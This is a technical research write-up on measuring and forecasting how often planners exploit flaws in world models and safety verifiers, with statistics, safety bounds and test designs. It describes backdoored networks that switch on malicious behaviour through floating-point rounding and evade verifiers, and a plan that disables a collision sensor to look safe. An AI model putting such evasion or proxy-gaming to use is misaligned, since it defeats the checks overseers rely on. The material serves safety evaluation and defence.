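Seeing no exploits in a set of draws can be weak evidence that p, the probability of an exploit on each draw, is zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about successes, which can have a nonzero probability even if none occur in the observed runs. If a tester sees no exploit in 10,000 independent draws on a task, they can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.0003. If p were 0.0003, 100,000 draws would almost certainly include an exploit.

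*PhAIL* (2026), a robot benchmark, similarly separates unfinished tasks from impossible ones. If time runs out while the robot is working, the benchmark treats the observation as censored, but it gives a hard failure an infinite completion time. For exploits, the tester would assign an infinite time only to tasks with independent proof that no exploit exists.

The hazard is the chance that the next draw is the first exploit, given that none has appeared so far. With independent draws and a single value of p, it equals p at every draw. If p follows a Beta distribution across tasks, the hazard at draw n is a/(a + b + n − 1). In the table's Beta example, it falls from 0.0001 at the first draw to about a third of that after 10,000 draws. It falls because the most vulnerable tasks have already had their first exploit, which leaves those with smaller p, even though no individual task has become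 safer.

Planners that adapt their samples don't have a constant hazard even on a single task. *On the Probability of First Success in Differential Evolution* (2026) studies an optimizer that, like CEM, builds new candidates from earlier ones. On one test function, all 51 runs reached the target, at an average time of 186 with a standard deviation of only 16. With a small constant hazard, the standard deviation would have been about as large as the average. On another function, over 90% of the runs had not succeeded when the budget ran out. The paper estimates the share of runs still unsuccessful over time with the Kaplan–Meier method, which doesn't assume a formula for the curve. At each step, the method multiplies that share by the fraction of the remaining runs that don't succeed at that step.

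A tester who also wants to compare tasks or world models can fit the hazard by logistic regression. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for the step at which an agent ends an episode. Each step has its own constant, so the hazard can rise or fall from one step to the next, and the experimental conditions shift the log odds. For CEM, each round of search would be a step.

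All of this applies only to the event that the planner has sampled an exploit, which can't be undone. A larger search can still replace an exploit with an honest plan as the planner's final choice. A survival curve can't represent that reversal, so the exploitation rate itself needs a separate measurement at each budget.

Recording the first exploit also takes many extra runs, because the tester has to execute candidates that the planner didn't choose. Jia and colleagues did this for goal completion by executing 900 of CEM's candidates on each of 64 tasks for two versions of the planner, or 115,200 simulator runs. With the standard version, the recorded candidates included a fully successful plan on 47 of the 64 tasks, and the candidate with the lowest predicted cost succeeded on 44.

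### How well repeated-sampling curves extrapolate

Researchers have tested the Beta curve mainly on language models. They let a model attempt a problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. This measure, called pass@k, corresponds to the share of tasks on which a planner has sampled an exploit.

Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and at 159 harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse. For each problem or request, the chance of having no success fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across them usually followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception, whose average failure rate on the harmful requests fell faster than any power law. Every request succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so it had none of the very resistant requests that produce a power law.

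Researchers often forecast such curves by fitting a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works badly. The points come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are more precise than others. The power law may also appear only at values of k beyond the data. In the Beta example above, the curve is close to a power law only when n is well above 5,000.

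Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem. They used roughly 1 to 100 samples per problem to predict pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000, then compared the predictions with results from 10,000 samples per problem. Their predictions were closer to the measured values than those of earlier methods for almost every sample budget and k. The straight-line fits often predicted success rates above 100%.

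Their success doesn't mean that the data determined the extrapolation. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per problem fix only the first n moments of the distribution of p (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ). Pass@k depends on the first k moments, so when k is greater than n, distributions that produce identical data can give different forecasts, even with an unlimited number of problems. In one example with n = 64, the unsolved share falls roughly as 1/k under one such distribution and exponentially under another.

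The size of this ambiguity varies. For Llama 3 70B on a set of mathematics problems, Singh and Singh calculated every forecast compatible with the results of 16 attempts per problem. The forecast share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts ranged from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to 3.1–3.2%. The measured share was 3.1%.

They also found that the Beta fit failed badly on a set of easier problems. The model solved each problem in more than 20% of attempts, except one that it solved in only 13 of 10,000. A Beta distribution cannot represent such an isolated case. The fit predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, about 200 times less than the 0.21% estimated from the full data. For a planner, the same error would mean missing a task where exploits are rare but possible, so the predicted curve would reach 100% too early.

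All these forecasts assume independent attempts with a fixed chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which later attempts use the results of earlier ones. CEM and MPPI are such methods, so the evidence supports the Beta curve for best-of-n planners at most.

### Forecasting the worst of many tasks

An operator may also want to extrapolate to more tasks at the same planner strength. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address a similar problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure the probability that each test query leads a model to produce some unwanted output, and try to predict the highest such probability in a much larger set of queries.

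The researchers convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). According to extreme value theory, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line in the tail, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Their prediction for the worst of 100,000 queries is the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed.

Forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries were tested against results for 10,000 to 90,000. For outputs containing information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability. This rose to 86% when 900 queries were used to predict 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the tail.

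Most of these tests read probabilities directly from the model, which a tester can't do with a planner in a simulator. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues had to estimate each p by sampling at least 100 outputs per query. They correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half 75% of the time. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) has since used the method to forecast the worst case of AI agents on new tasks.

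For a planner, each query becomes a task and p becomes the chance that a run on that task ends in an unsafe certified plan. If F(τ) is the share of tasks on which this chance is at most τ, the probability that it exceeds τ on at least one of N new tasks is 1 − F(τ)^N. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives this formula for queries. It has the same form as the rare-exploit curve, with tasks in place of plans. The new tasks must come from the same distribution as the test tasks, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ.

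### Fitting the curve and testing it

The following procedure is a proposal. At each planner strength n, the tester runs the planner several times on every task with different random seeds. For each task, the tester records m, the number of certified plans, and x, the number of those that were unsafe. Least squares on the percentages would give the same weight to 1 unsafe plan in 10 as to 100 in 1,000. A binomial likelihood avoids this, and for one task it is proportional to:

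∫ f(p) · ∏ₙ r(n, p)^x · (1 − r(n, p))^(m − x) dp

Here f is the distribution of p across tasks, r(n, p) is the candidate curve, and the product runs over all planner strengths. The tester multiplies the likelihoods of all tasks and chooses the parameters that maximize the result. To allow for tasks with no exploit, the tester multiplies the integral by 1 − π₀, then adds π₀ for each task where x was always zero. Such a task then counts partly as safe and partly as not yet exploited, in proportions that depend on the rest of the data.

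The number of tasks matters more than the number of runs per task for estimating the average rate. If results on the same task have correlation ρ, m runs give as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs, which is at most 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick estimated ρ at 0.41 to 0.61 for language models on mathematics problems, so 10,000 runs on each problem were equivalent to about two independent runs. But Singh and Singh's theorem shows that extrapolation needs many runs per task. A tester could do a moderate number of runs on every task, then add more on tasks with no exploit so far. Kazdan and colleagues recommend a similar strategy, and their likelihood allows for unequal numbers of runs.

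The candidates should include the single-p curve, the Beta curve with and without exploit-free tasks, and a curve that can fall. A constant rate and a logistic curve in ln n are useful simple baselines. The first three have no derivation for CEM or MPPI, but the tester can treat them as shapes to try.

The Beta and half-exploit-free columns in the table would both fit well up to n = 10,000, so a good fit to the existing data isn't enough to choose a curve. The tester should hold out the strongest planners, for example by fitting up to n = 1,000, recording each curve's predictions, and only then running n = 3,000 to 60,000. Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula on new data this way. The tester should prefer the curve that gives the held-out counts the highest likelihood. If a baseline does as well as a more complicated curve, the tester has no evidence for the mechanism behind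 the more complicated one.

The ceiling, 1 − π₀, needs its own confidence interval. One way to get it is to resample the tasks with replacement, keeping all the runs on each task together, then refit the curve, and repeat this a few hundred times. The interval will often be very wide. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the same problem with the training losses of language models. Curves fitted to independent samples of 128 small training runs agreed well near the data, but their estimated limits varied wildly. According to the paper, such limits are unreliable until the curve begins to flatten. If the interval for an exploitation curve includes 100%, the tester hasn't established a ceiling below 100%. Even if the ceiling is clear, the tester needs separate evidence that the larger budgets made the search stronger.

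For best-of-n, Singh and Singh also provide a cruder interval that requires no assumption about the distribution of p. Suppose a planner draws 1,000 samples on each of 200 randomly chosen tasks and finds no exploit on 180 of them. The 95% interval for the unexploited share at n = 1,000 is 85% to 94%. At ten times the budget, the share must lie between the tenth power of its value at n = 1,000 and that value itself. The interval at n = 10,000 therefore runs from 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, to 94%, so the planner will have sampled an exploit on between 6% and 80% of tasks. A fitted curve will give a much narrower range, but the extra precision comes from its assumed shape.

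## What a sound bound predicts as the planner grows stronger

A proof could limit the exploitation rate at every planner strength without any curve fitting, but that depends on what it proves. Suppose the operator of the warehouse robot receives one of these assurances:

- Every certified plan has at most a 2% chance of a collision in the real warehouse.
- Of the plans drawn at random from the base plan distribution, at most one in a million causes a collision.
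- Every certified plan has at most a 2% chance of a collision in a warehouse that matches the map.

Only the bound on every plan in the real warehouse limits the curve no matter how strong the planner is, although people could call any of these a safety guarantee.

### A bound on every real plan

If no certified plan has a real failure probability above b, the expected exploitation rate can't exceed b, because it is an average of these probabilities over the chosen plans. This holds for best-of-n, CEM and any other planner, as long as it chooses a plan before the random outcome is drawn. A planner with access to the simulator's random seed could search many plans that each fail 2% of the time and pick one that will fail with that seed.

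A sound bound b rules out a rate of unsafe plans clearly above b, but it doesn't predict a plateau. Under a 2% bound, the rate can climb from 0.01% to 1.9% as the search grows, or stay at 0.3% over the whole tested range and climb later. A flat stretch well below b therefore needs some other explanation. If a tester executes 500 certified plans on independent tasks and 20 turn out unsafe, a 2% bound is almost certainly false, because if it held, 20 or more failures would occur at most about 0.3% of the time.

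To cover every real plan, the world model must allow for everything the real environment can do, so guaranteed safe AI calls for a model that overestimates effects where feasible. The warehouse map could mark every area not surveyed since the last building work as possibly blocked. The verifier would then reject routes through those areas, including the route through the wall missing from the map, even if nobody had found that wall. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes a related method called safe policy improvement. It keeps a set of models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. The method needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale to general environments.

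*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound of this kind for a system that learns its world model. The system starts with a prior probability for each of a countable set of theories about the world and updates these probabilities as data arrive. To bound the chance that an action causes harm, it uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every time and for all actions at once, so searching through more actions doesn't weaken it.

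The true theory must have a nonzero prior probability, and the operator has to choose α without knowing that probability. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α must be below about 0.00005.

The 5% applies to the whole data set, not to each plan separately. Suppose the system allows only actions whose bound is 1% or less. For at least 95% of possible data sets, no planner can exceed 1%. For the rest there is no limit, and a strong planner might reach 100%. Averaged over data sets, the rate could be as high as 6%, and a tester with one data set can't tell which kind it is.

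### An average over random plans

The figure of one in a million could come from a very large number of test runs, from checks of the model on sampled transitions, or from a calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of such a calculation from safety engineering, where two redundant components fail independently and their combined failure rate is the product of their separate rates. If each of two independent obstacle detectors fails on one plan in a thousand, both fail on one in a million.

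*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates an average guarantee with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely to be fine even if nobody has inspected any of the apples, but a planner doesn't pick at random.

For best-of-n, it is easy to calculate how far selection can erode the guarantee. Let p be the share of base plans that are unsafe. The chosen plan is one of the n draws, so it can be unsafe only if at least one draw is, and the chance of that is at most np. The exact distribution that Beirami and colleagues derive gives the same limit for each plan separately. Let F be the share of base plans that score no higher than a given plan, and F⁻ the share that score strictly lower. If no two plans have the same score, best-of-n returns this plan with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, which factors as:

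Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ = (F − F⁻) · [Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²·F⁻ + … + (F⁻)ⁿ⁻¹]

The difference F − F⁻ is the plan's probability under the base distribution, and the bracket contains n terms, none larger than 1. Best-of-n therefore makes any plan, or any set of plans, at most n times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If a plan drawn from the base distribution is unsafe with probability p = 0.000001 and n = 1,000, the chosen plan is unsafe at most 0.1% of the time.

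A tester may know only the planner's KL distance, which gives a much weaker limit. Let r be the chance that the chosen plan is unsafe. Sorting plans into safe and unsafe can't increase the KL distance, so:

KL ≥ r·ln(r/p) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) ≥ r·ln(1/p) − ln 2

The last step drops a term that is never negative and uses the fact that −r·ln r − (1 − r)·ln(1 − r) is at most ln 2. Rearranging gives:

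r ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, use this inequality to show that a learning algorithm generalizes well if its output reveals little about its training data. For p = 0.000001, the inequality's denominator is 13.8, so the limit is 48% at 5.9 nats, the KL distance of best-of-1,000.

| Plans drawn (n) | Limit from n | KL distance (nats) | Limit from KL distance alone |
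|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.4 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.9 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10.5 | 81% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 12.8 | 98% |

A planner could reach the 48% while staying only about 5.9 nats from the base plan distribution, by choosing an unsafe plan in 48% of its runs and otherwise drawing a safe plan at random. The number of draws limits the factor by which any one plan can become likelier. The KL distance limits only the average logarithm of that factor, so a planner can use nearly all of the distance on a few plans. A planner that always chooses an unsafe plan needs at least ln(1/p), or 13.8 nats. Best-of-n reaches that distance at about 2.7 million draws, when the chance of having drawn an unsafe plan is 93%.

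The limit based on n doesn't apply to CEM, because CEM's later rounds no longer sample from the base distribution. The limit based on KL distance still holds, but in the ten-number illustration CEM's final distribution was at least 23 nats from its starting distribution. At that distance the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict how often CEM's plans are unsafe, even though only one random plan in a million is unsafe.

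A designer can also limit the erosion directly with quantilization, which ranks plans by predicted score and picks one at random from a top share, such as the best 0.1%. With that share, no plan is more than 1,000 times likelier to be chosen than if the planner picked at random from all the plans, however many it scores. The planner loses some performance because it uses a typical plan from the top 0.1% instead of the best one it found. As *Embedded Agency* points out, the designer still has to estimate the expected error and decide how much risk is acceptable.

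An average guarantee helps predict an exploitation rate only if it is averaged over certified plans alone, because a verifier can weaken a guarantee averaged over all base plans. Suppose one in a million base plans is unsafe, and the verifier certifies only 1% of base plans but accepts all the unsafe ones. One certified plan in 10,000 is then unsafe, and the best of 1,000 certified plans can be unsafe almost 10% of the time.

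### A proof about the map, and the exploitability theorem

The remaining assurance covers every plan, but only in a warehouse that matches the map. If the tester judged plans in the world model instead of the ground truth, the rate would stay below 2% at any planner strength. The real rate can still rise, as it does in the warehouse illustration. Measuring both rates on the same plans helps locate the problem. A rate above 2% in the model suggests a faulty verifier, while a low rate in the model and a rising real rate means the problem is outside the proof.

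*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, and explains why imperfect models usually are. Let J(π) be the expected total discounted reward of a policy π in reality, and J′(π) the total the model predicts.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, the model is exploitable unless it orders all the policies correctly or either J or J′ is the same for all of them. The proof depends on how J and J′ respond to small changes in a policy. If some change raises J and lowers J′, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the open subset, J and J′ always rise in the same direction there. Because both are ratios of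 polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to all policies, so the two orderings are identical.

The theorem still applies when the planner is restricted to nearly deterministic policies, because the set of these policies also contains an open subset. A planner restricted to a finite list of policies, such as a robot that chooses among 1,000 fixed routes, is not covered by the theorem.

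In 2022, Skalse and colleagues proved that for almost any finite list of policies and any true reward, some imperfect proxy reward never reverses a preference between policies. It only turns some real differences into ties, or some ties into differences. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example where this guarantee fails for world models. In a task with two states, one policy earns the reward in both, one in neither and one in a single state. The policies keep this order however actions move the agent between states, so every world model ranks them correctly and an imperfect model without reversals can't exist. The example doesn't show that planners always exploit their models on finite lists, since no model can be exploited here. The paper leaves open which tasks and lists allow a safe but imperfect model.

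The paper also defines a milder notion that ignores small reversals. A model is ε-exploitable if there is a pair of policies for which the true difference and the predicted difference have opposite signs and both exceed ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let D be the model's largest error, over all states and actions, in the probability of any set of next states. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for discount factor γ, is at most:

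H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/D)] / 2

With ε = 1 and D = 0.01, this safe horizon is 11 steps. With D = 0.0001 it is 101 steps, so planning about ten times further ahead requires a model a hundred times more accurate. A simpler sufficient condition is a horizon shorter than √(ε/D). The proof shows that within the safe horizon, the model's predicted value for any policy is off by at most ε, so a planner that chooses the policy with the highest predicted value gives up at most 2ε of real value. For a missing wall, where D = 1, the safe horizon is 1 + ε. With ε = 1 this is two steps. The total reward over two steps is at most 2, so the tolerated reversal is half of that maximum.

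These results are about how a model ranks plans, and a model can rank plans wrongly while its bounds on outcomes remain true. Suppose one route has a 0.1% chance of a collision and another has 0.5%. A cautious model might give upper bounds of 1% for the first and 0.8% for the second. A planner that minimizes the bound will choose the more dangerous route, but both bounds are correct and the exploitation rate stays below 0.8%. The paper distinguishes its criterion from worst-case methods, which bound a policy's value under uncertainty about the model. The theorem is a good reason to expect planners to misrank certified plans, at least in environments with finitely many states and actions, but it doesn't invalidate a bound that holds in the real environment.

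### How a bound that looks sound can fail

The most obvious danger is a false assumption. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes a delivery robot that has trained mainly in one corridor and finds a rarely used shortcut. The model predicts the shortcut is safe, but forklifts the robot has never encountered also use it. Many estimates of a learned model's error assume the data distribution stays the same. Stronger search changes that distribution by sending the robot to places where it has little data.

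The calculation with two obstacle detectors assumed that they fail independently. If both detectors miss glass walls, and one route in a thousand crosses a glass wall, the true p is at least 0.001. The limit for best-of-1,000 then rises from 0.1% to 100%, and if such routes score best, the robot crashes 63% of the time. Redundant checks protect less against a planner than against chance errors, because a planner can select routes that all of the checks wrongly pass.

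Rounding can also make a proof fail to hold for the deployed network. A verifier for neural networks usually proves a statement about a function on real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

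Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid sums like these in a network that recognizes handwritten digits and used the results to switch a malicious behaviour on or off. On the same GPU and with the same software, one version classified 0.11% of test images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time. They tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers on four such designs. All ten detected the easiest design, four detected a harder one, and none detected the network that responded to numerical precision or the one that responded to rare orders of summation. The rare-order network never showed the malicious behaviour in the eight environments they tried, but they argue that a verifier should still detect it, because nobody can list every order a deployed system might use.

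This matters for a planner whenever the verifier's proof covers a neural network, such as a learned world model or the network that controls the robot. But the researchers planted these faults, and the experiment doesn't show that a planner would find numerical faults by searching. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warns that malicious inputs can also exploit rounding. A planner controls only the inputs, so it would presumably have to find plans that meet the specification by less than the rounding error. A safety margin larger than that error should prevent this in an ordinary network, but it wouldn't help with a planted switch. Szász and colleagues offer no practical verifier that solves the problem, but they expect one to need a deterministic system whose exact order of operations, precision and rounding the proof can follow.

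A sound bound limits only how often the hazards in its specification occur. A proof that the robot touches no obstacle, for example, does not limit how often it blocks a fire exit. If the ground truth counts a blocked exit as unsafe, the measured exploitation rate can exceed the bound at every planner strength, even for plans drawn at random, although the bound still holds for the specification.

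Unrecorded harm raises a related difficulty. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts recorded harm. No data can separate the two until the recording first fails. A cautious system with a small enough α keeps both theories in its plausible set, so it could avoid tampering with the records if the first theory treats tampering as harmful. A tester faces the same problem, because a plan that disables the collision sensor will look safe in the results.

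### Bounds so cautious that almost nothing passes

A sound bound can still be too loose to be useful. If the model may be wrong with probability 0.001 at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% chance that the plan meets its specification. The bound therefore allows an exploitation rate of up to 63%, and measuring a lower rate is no evidence that the bound limits exploitation. Bengio and colleagues also derive a weaker version of their bound, which divides by δ times the prior probability of the true theory. With δ = 5% and 1,024 equally likely theories, this multiplies the estimate by about 20,000, so the result can easily exceed 1 and rule out nothing.

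They tested the stronger bound on a simple game. In each of up to 25 rounds, an agent chooses one of ten options and receives a random reward, but a reward above a set threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. A guardrail blocks any option whose estimated chance of an explosion is too high. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died and earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few options and the agent died often. Intermediate values did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions, but the theorem guarantees nothing at those values. Because the game has 1,024 equally likely reward rules, the guarantee requires α to be below about 0.001.

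For large α, the estimates were at or above the true risk for a large share of all options, but they were usually too low for options with a true 50% chance of an explosion. A planner that seeks high rewards would tend to choose these options, because high rewards cause the explosions. Checking the bound only on average would have missed these underestimates.

A limit on the risk of each step can also be too weak for a whole plan. Even a guardrail that used the true rules failed to prevent many deaths when it allowed a 10% risk in each round, because taking that risk for 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

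The exploitation rate alone can't reveal a verifier that is too strict, as these invented results for 1,000 tasks show:

| Invented results | Strict verifier | Moderate verifier | Lax verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a certified plan | 5 | 600 | 980 |
| Unsafe certified plans | 0 | 6 | 49 |
| Exploitation rate | 0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 95% upper limit on that rate | 45% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Tasks completed safely | 4 | 560 | 900 |

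The strict verifier has the lowest exploitation rate, but with only five plans, the true rate could be as high as 45%. It also lets the robot complete only four tasks. If a verifier rejected every plan, its exploitation rate would be undefined, because the denominator would be zero.

A tester should therefore report the acceptance rate beside the exploitation rate at every planner strength. It makes sense to measure acceptance both as the share of base plans that the verifier certifies and as the share of tasks on which the planner returns a certified plan. The second share can rise as search grows even when the verifier and the first share stay the same. If the verifier accepts one base plan in a thousand and the planner keeps any plan that passes, it finds a certified plan on about 10% of tasks with 100 draws and on 63% with 1,000.

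The other figure to report is task value, the average real benefit over all tasks, including those with no certified plan. On these tasks the robot needs a fallback, such as staying where it is, and the tester should count whatever the fallback achieves. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because even a very large data set can fail to rule out simple theories that treat harmless actions as harmful. One suggestion is to have the system learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. The fallback can also cause accidents, for example when the robot stops in the path of a forklift, and the tester has to count these separately.

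## Plateaus caused by limited search

An exploitation curve can be flat because the planner hasn't searched hard enough to find exploits. Suppose that on every warehouse task, one certified plan in a million is an exploit, and every exploit outscores every honest plan. A tester runs best-of-1,000 on 300 tasks and executes the chosen plans. The planner has drawn 300,000 plans, so the probability that it never drew an exploit is 0.999999^300,000, or about 74%. If the tester also runs 300 tasks each at n = 1, 10 and 100, there is still about a 72% chance that all four points are zero and the curve is flat over a thousandfold increase in search.

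A careful tester would report an upper limit on the failure rate along with the zero observed failures. If the true failure rate at n = 1,000 is r, then 300 safe plans in a row have probability (1 − r)^300, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. More generally, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/m after m plans without a failure, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. The 1% limit is correct here, since the true rate at n = 1,000 is 0.1%. But it applies only to the planner at n = 1,000, and the true rate at n = 1,000,000 is 63%.

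Testing more plans at n = 1,000 is a poor way to learn about the stronger planner at n = 1,000,000. To rule out an exploit rate above 5% for the stronger planner, the tester would need about 58,000 safe plans in a row at n = 1,000, which takes about 58 million draws. Testing the stronger planner directly requires 59 safe plans in a row, which takes 59 million draws. Extrapolating from n = 1,000 therefore saves almost no search, needs about a thousand times as many executions, and works only if exploits are equally rare on every task.

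A success rate that stays level as search grows doesn't rule out rare exploits. Li and colleagues compare a reduced search budget with the full one on the same episodes, count the episodes that only one of them solves, and compute the probability that the loss in success is within a set tolerance. With one world model on the block-pushing task PushT, planners succeeded 96% of the time whether they scored 2,400 or 9,000 plans, though they took different actions. This is good evidence that the extra search doesn't help with the task. It is almost no evidence about whether a one-in-a-million exploit exists, because 9,000 random plans would include one less than 1% of the time.

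### Scoring a plan that is known to work

A planner can fail because it never tried a good plan or because it scored a bad one higher. Jia and colleagues separate these cases with a known-solution probe, which follows a similar test in machine translation. They take 30 steps from a recorded demonstration, replay the actions in the simulator and make the final state the goal, so the recorded actions solve the task by construction. On Wall, they wrote a path through the door instead. They then score this solution with the planner's own cost function. If it scores better than every candidate CEM evaluated, the search failed. Otherwise the scoring failed, because under the model's predictions a candidate scored at least as well as a plan that works.

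| Task | World model | CEM failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, development tasks | DINO-WM | 20 | 17 |
| PushT, official episodes | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld (robot arm) | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld (robot arm) | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa (kitchen robot) | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa (kitchen robot) | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

On the PushT development tasks, Jia and colleagues had recorded only 900 of CEM's 9,000 candidates, so the comparison may have missed one with a lower cost. But a further check supports limited search as the cause. When they added 100 noisy copies of the known solution to the candidates and kept the lowest-cost plan, successes rose from 44 to 63 of 64 tasks, so the cost function could identify good plans that CEM had not found.

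On Metaworld, inaccurate predictions caused the failures. With DINO-WM, the median predicted cost was 0.58 for the known solution and 0.32 for CEM's lowest-cost candidate. In the simulator, the known solution's cost was 0 and the candidate's median was 0.63. The same cost function separated successes from failures well when applied to real outcomes (AUROC 0.94) but hardly better than chance when applied to predicted ones (0.54).

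A search label means that the planner would have preferred this particular solution if the search had found it, but a larger search may still miss it. A scoring label doesn't rule out other good plans that the search missed. The proportion of each label depends on the setting. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the PushT goal, DINO-WM's scoring failures rose from 3 of 20 failures to 13 of 25.

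They also made the search four times larger, going from 300 to 1,200 candidates per round. If search is the problem, a plan with a lower predicted cost should usually have a lower real cost too. They predicted that the rank correlation between the change in predicted cost and the change in real cost would exceed 0.2 on PushT and stay below 0.2 on Metaworld. For the two models, it was 0.51 and 0.24 on PushT, and −0.10 and −0.02 on Metaworld. The contrast between the environments is clear only for DINO-WM, since the interval for JEPA-WM includes zero. With DINO-WM, success rose from 62 to 70 of 96 episodes on PushT and fell from 45 to 43 of 112 tasks on Metaworld. The larger search still lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 Metaworld tasks, which the nearly level success rate does not show.

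The predicted cost is the first thing to check when an exploitation curve is flat. If the cost is still falling at the largest budget, the planner is still finding better-scoring plans and the flat stretch may end. If it has stopped falling, the planner may have found the best plan or may be stuck. In one PushT episode, a variant of CEM with smoother random noise lowered its best cost only from 1.10 to 1.02 in 30 rounds, while ordinary CEM lowered its own from 1.13 to 0.11. The variant had driven the robot's pusher off the canvas, where the cost function is flat.

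A curve can also start at too large a search budget. On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues cut the search to 30 candidates per round, or 450 in all, and every failure was still a scoring failure. A tester whose smallest budget was 450 plans might therefore see only the plateau and miss the rise before it. This is another reason to include a point for random plans.

### Planting an exploit

The same probe works for safety if the tester replaces the known solution with a plan that is dangerous in the ground truth. The plan can come from an earlier accident, or the tester can create one by deleting a wall from the map. This adaptation is a proposal, and it has three possible results:

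| Result for the dangerous plan | What kept the planner from choosing it |
|---|---|
| The verifier rejects it | The verifier |
| The verifier accepts it, and it outscores every certified plan the planner scored | Limited search |
| The verifier accepts it, but the chosen plan outscores it | The model's ranking |

If an exploit outscores the plan that best-of-n chose, limited search explains why the planner missed it, since the planner would have chosen the exploit if it had drawn it. CEM is less predictable because the exploit would be only one of the ten or thirty candidates that determine the next distribution, and later rounds may lose it. The tester should therefore insert the exploit into a real CEM run and see which plan comes out. If the chosen plan outscores the exploit, a stronger planner would not choose this exploit over that plan, but it may find others that score better.

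The tester can next estimate how much search the planner would need to find the exploit. Jia and colleagues added four levels of random noise to their known solutions, and the share that still succeeded fell from 98% to 4% as the noise grew. A tester can do the same with an exploit and record how much noise can be added before the plan becomes safe or loses its certificate. If a plan has ten numbers and each must fall in a range that a random draw hits a quarter of the time, random sampling produces the exploit about once in a million draws. Best-of-n then needs about 700,000 draws for an even chance of finding it. CEM may need far fewer if the predicted cost falls gradually as plans approach the exploit.

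Planting flaws of different rarity shows how rare an exploit can be before the planner is likely to miss it. Suppose the tester deletes walls so that one route in 100 passes through a missing wall on 60 tasks, one in 10,000 on another 60, and one in a million on 60 more. Best-of-1,000 should choose such a route on all of the first group, about six of the second and none of the third. If the curve on the unaltered tasks is flat at zero, the tester can conclude that exploits as common as one in 100 are probably absent, but not that rarer ones are. The tester must exclude the altered tasks when calculating the exploitation rate.

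A planner that finds every planted flaw could still miss natural ones. Testers plant the errors they can think of, such as missing walls. In the Wall experiments by Tian and colleagues, the model had learned the wrong distance for each action because its data was badly labelled, and few testers would have planted that error.

### Changing the search and removing its limits

Several optimizers can level off at similar scores even when a better planner could score higher. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* reports an example for task success. On a 100-step version of TwoRoom, CEM, MPPI and the gradient optimizer Adam succeeded 73%, 68% and 68% of the time with LeWorldModel and the same learned value function. The paper's trained planner, RP1, succeeded 99% of the time. With a second world model, the three standard methods reached 49% to 53% and RP1 reached 94%. Part of RP1's advantage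 may come from clipping its actions to stay near the training data, which avoids model errors.

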